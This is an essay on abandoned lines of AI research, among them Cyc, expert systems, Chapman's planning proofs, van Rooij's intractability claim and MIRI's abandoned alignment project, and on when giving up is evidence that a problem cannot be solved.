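Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program Eurisko, thought expert systems broke down easily because they lacked common sense. A medical program might diagnose measles in a rusty car because nobody had told it that cars don't get sick. In 1984 Lenat started the Cyc project at the research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. He planned to have his staff write everyday knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time, until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

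In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it contained more than 24 million statements, and people had spent well over 1,000 person-years on it. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the project had clearly used several times the planned effort without Cyc becoming able to educate itself. Because Lenat specified the amount of work in advance, this failure leaves less doubt than most missed forecasts about whether people tried hard enough.

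The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure, but Lenat's company sold it to businesses and government agencies for nearly thirty years. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could become more trustworthy by using explicit reasoning like Cyc's. Such combinations may yet prove valuable, but language models have so far acquired most of their everyday knowledge without that kind of reasoning. By about 2020, models trained on ordinary text could identify what the pronoun referred to in most sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen and the demonstrators.

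### Comparing the cases

| Line of research | Years pursued | Why people gave it up | Years until success | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958–1969 | No way to train several layers; funders preferred symbolic AI | 17 to back-propagation, 43 to the 2012 contest | The old idea, with a new training method and far more data and computing power |
| Machine translation | 1954–1966 | Poor, slow output and little need for it | About 44, by Liberman's judgement of 2010 | New ideas |
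| Speech recognition | 1952–1969 | Pierce's attack; few clear results | 15 to IBM's dictation system, about 41 to wide use | New ideas |
| General-purpose robots using logic | 1960s–1973 in Britain | Combinatorial explosion; Lighthill's report | None in the original form | Some of the parts |
| Expert systems | 1960s–late 1980s | Costly to maintain; failed on unforeseen cases | None as a route to general AI | Narrow uses only |
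| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | The plan ended with little demand for its machines | None | Parallel computers, for other methods |
| Cyc | 1984 to the present | Most researchers never joined it | None so far | Language models do part of the intended job |

Neural networks are the only case in the table where researchers returned to an abandoned method and it succeeded. The other classifications depend on whether a line of research is defined by its problem or its method. Translation and speech recognition are problems, so any method that solves them counts as a success, even though the machine translation methods of the 1950s never came back. Expert systems and Cyc are methods, so they succeed only if people return to them. Cyc would look more successful if it were judged by its problem, giving machines common sense, because research on that problem has advanced a great deal since 1984.

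The three successes are also partly connected, which is one reason they took such similar lengths of time. All three needed cheap computing and large digital collections of text, pictures or sound, and neural networks then became the main method in the other two fields.

These seven cases are the best known in the history of AI, not a random sample. Smaller efforts such as Goertzel's Webmind are easier to overlook, and no one has written the history of most methods that a few researchers tried and dropped. We therefore can't use the three successes out of seven to estimate how often abandoned ideas succeed.

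## When is giving up evidence that a problem cannot be solved?

When able people abandon a problem, others often conclude that nobody can solve it. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Able people tried to solve the problem.
2. They gave up.
3. People are likelier to give up on a problem that can't be solved than on one that can.
4. So the problem probably can't be solved.

"Tried" can mean anything from the thousand person-years that went into Cyc to the three years that Webmind's money lasted. Short attempts often fail even at solvable problems, so their failure is weak evidence. "Gave up" is just as vague. Winograd dropped a method but still expected AI to happen. Often only some of the researchers have stopped, or only their funders. When American agencies stopped paying for machine translation, a few projects carried on.

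People probably give up more often on unsolvable problems than on solvable ones, but some solvable problems need tools that don't exist yet. Someone in 1965 whose method needed the computers of 2012 would have been about as likely to fail as someone whose problem had no solution.

Suppose people abandon a problem with probability 0.95 if nobody can ever solve it, 0.9 if it needs resources that aren't available yet, and 0.3 if they could solve it at the time. These numbers are invented. For someone who began by thinking the three cases equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of "never":

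0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30) = 0.44

| When people could solve it | Chance that they give up | Probability before | Probability after they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.95 | 33% | 44% |
| Not yet | 0.90 | 33% | 42% |
| Now | 0.30 | 33% | 14% |

People are about three times as likely to give up on a problem that can never be solved as on one that can be solved now, so their giving up counts heavily against the problem being solvable now. But they are only 1.06 times as likely to give up on a problem that can never be solved as on one that cannot be solved yet. It would take about 21 independent abandonments to separate "never" from "not yet" as firmly as one separates "never" from "now". Even 21 might not be enough in practice, because teams that lack the same computers will fail for the same reason, so their failures are not independent.

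Even if people are more likely to give up on a problem that can't be solved, whether their giving up makes it probably unsolvable also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone might start by giving a 5 per cent chance that the problem can never be solved, 60 per cent that it can be solved but not yet, and 35 per cent that it can be solved now. After learning that people gave up, they would move to 7, 78 and 15 per cent. This person can accept every premise and still think the problem is almost certainly solvable.

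### When abandonment counts for more

Giving up is better evidence that a problem cannot be solved when several independent teams have made a large effort, because a single team can fail through bad management or bad luck. The evidence is better still if the teams used methods with little in common. Cyc was a very large effort, but it was made by one organisation using one method.

An identified obstacle is better evidence than a long list of failures, because other people can examine whether it would stop every method. For some two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Their failures suggested that it was impossible, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it in 1882. Minsky and Papert also had proofs, but these covered only simple perceptrons, and their guess about larger networks was wrong.

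The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the available resources are about to change. Suppose computers become a hundred times faster after the first abandonment, and people try again and give up again. If the faster computers cut the chance of giving up under "not yet" from 0.9 to 0.4, the second abandonment raises "never" from 44 to 67 per cent and lowers "not yet" from 42 to 27. A failure after the missing resource has arrived is therefore much stronger evidence that the problem cannot be solved than another failure without it. Computing power has grown throughout the history of AI, so people nearly always gave up before much better machines arrived.

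### A failing programme and its goal

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested a way to judge whether a line of research is in trouble before everyone has left it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he thought of a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, such as Newton's laws. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example about which other bodies are nearby. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers keep the laws and change an assumption, perhaps by looking for another planet that nobody has seen.

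Sticking with a research programme after its predictions fail can be good science or a way of dodging the evidence. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its new theories predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. A prediction is surprising if neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom would lead people to expect it. A programme is degenerating if its theories predict nothing new, or if the predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures away.

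Lakatos's test fits AI research only roughly, because AI researchers mostly build things. When Cyc fell far behind its plan, its builders kept their central idea and added more statements, which looks like degeneration. Some neural network researchers predicted that larger networks would keep improving, while Goertzel expected the improvement to stall. The researchers' prediction succeeded, and because a rival had expected the opposite, that success counts as progress by Lakatos's standard.

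The failure of a research programme does not show that its goal is impossible, because another programme may reach it. Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued that astronomers had good reasons to replace Ptolemy's earth-centred system with Copernicus's. But astronomers would have been wrong to conclude from Ptolemy's difficulties that nobody could predict the positions of the planets. Likewise, the collapse of expert systems does not rule out other routes to human-level AI.

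A judgement that a research programme is degenerating is also not final, since Lakatos insisted that such programmes can recover. In the 1970s, with his active help, Peter Urbach argued that the attempt to explain differences in IQ scores between groups by their environment was a degenerating programme. He thought the rival explanation by heredity was doing better. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain.

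Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, saw a dilemma. If funders have to drop degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if nobody has to act on the judgement that a programme is degenerating, that judgement has no clear purpose. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists or funders what to do.

That leaves funders without guidance, as Feyerabend complained, but the distinction helps us interpret their decisions. A government may sensibly stop paying for research that it expects to succeed in thirty years, because the money can do more elsewhere in the meantime. Its decision to stop need not mean that it thinks the research will never succeed.

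### What Chapman proved about planning

A proof that nobody can solve a problem would be much stronger evidence than any number of abandoned projects. Computer scientists have proved something close to this by showing that some problems are intractable, in the strict sense that the computing they need grows too fast with the size of the problem to be feasible.

*Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman 1985, published as a journal article in 1987) studies programs that have to reach several goals at once. This well-known work made Chapman doubt the available approaches to AI. Suppose blocks A and B are on a table, C is on top of A, and the program has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If the program starts by putting B on C, it can't pick up A, because C is still on top of it. If it clears A and puts it on B, it can't then move B, because A is on top of it. The program has to put C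 on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Chapman's program TWEAK found this order by leaving the sequence of steps open until a conflict required a particular order.

A plan that leaves the order of its steps open stands for many complete plans. Twenty steps can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. TWEAK had to determine whether a fact, such as "B has nothing on it", would be true at a given point in the plan whatever the order. Chapman found a rule for checking this without going through every order, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for twenty steps. He also proved that TWEAK would find a plan whenever one existed.

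However, Chapman's rule works only if an action always has the same effects. Suppose block D has room for two others, and three steps each put a block on it. Each step needs a free space on D. The rule checks the other two steps separately, so it doesn't detect that they fill D together, though neither does alone. TWEAK's way of describing actions couldn't even represent blocks of different sizes, and Chapman called it almost useless for real-world planning.

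He proved that checking whether a fact will certainly be true is *NP-hard* when the effects of actions can depend on the circumstances. This means that a fast method that was always right could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any of the hardest problems in that family, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Chapman also proved that planning is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can determine, for every planning problem, whether it has a solution. He warned that this proof was weaker than it looked. It relied on a starting situation with infinitely many facts, and it showed that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that finding it is complicated. A second proof covered finite starting situations but required richer actions. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *When is Planning Decidable?*, later worked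 out conditions under which planning is decidable and others under which it isn't.

Chapman saw three ways around the NP-hardness result. The cases that come up in practice might be easy, which he doubted but thought experiments should settle. A planner could be allowed to produce plans that sometimes don't quite work. Or it could use different methods for different kinds of problem. He noted that people seem to improvise, doing something easy and fixing it when it fails. So even if his theorems exclude a planner that is general, fast and always right, they don't exclude human-level AI, because people don't plan that way either.

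Some researchers nevertheless used his results to argue that planners of TWEAK's type would never handle richer actions. Kambhampati and Nau (1996) called this a misconception in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*. A planner only needs to produce a good plan that it can check, not judge every possible unfinished plan.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They concluded that any systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

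They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and wants to learn human behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length, that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*

Here *s* is a situation, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of things a person might do in it, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 are human-like, a program that guesses at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The extra amount *ε* can be small, so Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than guessing. If even this is intractable, building real human-level AI by learning from examples should be too.

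The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The solver gets a source of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. With a fast way of learning behaviour, anyone could do this by learning a program from some of the examples and testing it on others. If the program beat a coin toss, a perfect short program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. Because the puzzle is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no fast way of learning behaviour exists.

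According to Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the flaw is that the puzzle's questions can come from almost any source. To solve it, Ingenia would need a method that could learn from any examples a fast program can generate, but to build human-like AI, she only needs one that can learn from examples of human behaviour, which have a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Some sources, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, are thought to be unlearnable, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles them.

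Guerzhoy pointed out that the same proof would work with the labels on a collection of photographs in place of human behaviour. It would show that no program could learn to label the photographs, although Krizhevsky's network learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that no program could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

He compared the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because other puzzles of its type are hard. These puzzles give a list of conditions, such as "P is true or Q is false or R is true", and the solver must choose which statements are true so that every condition holds. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly, but there is a fast method for those in which every condition mentions only two statements. A worst-case proof is about the hardest cases in a class, so it applies in practice only if someone shows that the cases people meet are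 among the hard ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues called their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they had given Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replied that they had made her task easier in some ways but possibly harder in another, by requiring her to learn from arbitrary sources. That seems right, and it means the result isn't a lower bound.

A defender could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out very complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as enciphering a message with a secret random key. No program can learn to predict the result from other examples, but neither can another person, so a machine that failed at this would be no worse than a human.

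Real learning programs also start with useful assumptions. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a structure that suits natural pictures. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language, reported that van Rooij, in a talk, presented the theorem as applying "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The claim sounds much stronger than it is if that qualification is left out.

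Guerzhoy said he had not shown that programs can learn to behave like people in every respect. He thinks a sound proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for the assumptions built into particular learning programs. Until someone provides such a proof, the theorem is almost no evidence about whether human-level AI is feasible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that machines will therefore never cope with open-ended environments. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because some tests are flawed and the answers may have been in the models' training data. Their criticism of benchmarks is often fair. But a machine doesn't need an exact model of a person to do what the person does, just as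 two colleagues can do the same job without being able to predict each other.

### The alignment research that MIRI gave up

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2017 Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started several new lines of research on it. Nate Soares, its executive director, was most excited about a search for new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations were meant to work without the kind of training used for today's neural networks.

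At the end of 2019 MIRI saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

This abandonment meets few of the conditions for strong evidence about alignment in general. The effort lasted about three years. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020, which also covered other research and moving staff during the pandemic. Only one organisation did the work, so there were no independent teams to compare. MIRI was looking for one kind of foundation. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most other proposals, but they had not tried most of them.

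Soares's uncertainty about the cause also means that no specific obstacle had been identified. Outsiders can't easily look for one, because MIRI kept most of this research private. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* confirmed that the institute had adopted this policy years earlier for fear of speeding up the development of superintelligent AI. If that fear was justified, secrecy may have been wise, but it prevents other researchers from telling whether the problem was the idea or how MIRI pursued it.

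Time pressure weakens the evidence further, because people in a hurry give up on problems they could solve with more time. Soares wrote that they lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. If a deadline raised the chance of abandoning a problem solvable with existing tools from 0.3 to 0.8 in the invented example above, giving up would be only about 1.2 times as likely under "never" as under "now", instead of three times.

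MIRI did not claim that alignment was unsolvable. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue the project. MIRI also continued other mathematical research on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Its statement is good evidence that the project would not produce results in the time its leaders thought they had. It is also some evidence that alignment is hard, since capable people with reasons for optimism made little progress. But it can't show that other methods will fail, particularly methods for aligning neural networks, which the project set out to avoid.

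MIRI later put policy and public communication ahead of research and began to argue for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. One reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, reasoning that if alignment research couldn't be sped up, AI development would have to be slowed down. A halt makes sense if alignment is solvable but needs more time, and even more sense if alignment is impossible, so we can't tell from the new strategy which is true.

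Some researchers have also tried to prove that alignment is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that there are mathematical barriers to finding a safe system, checking that it is safe and training it. As with van Rooij's theorem, one objection is that people might still be able to build an AI system that is easy to check, even if nobody can check an arbitrary one. MIRI hoped for something similar in 2017, when it set out to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent.
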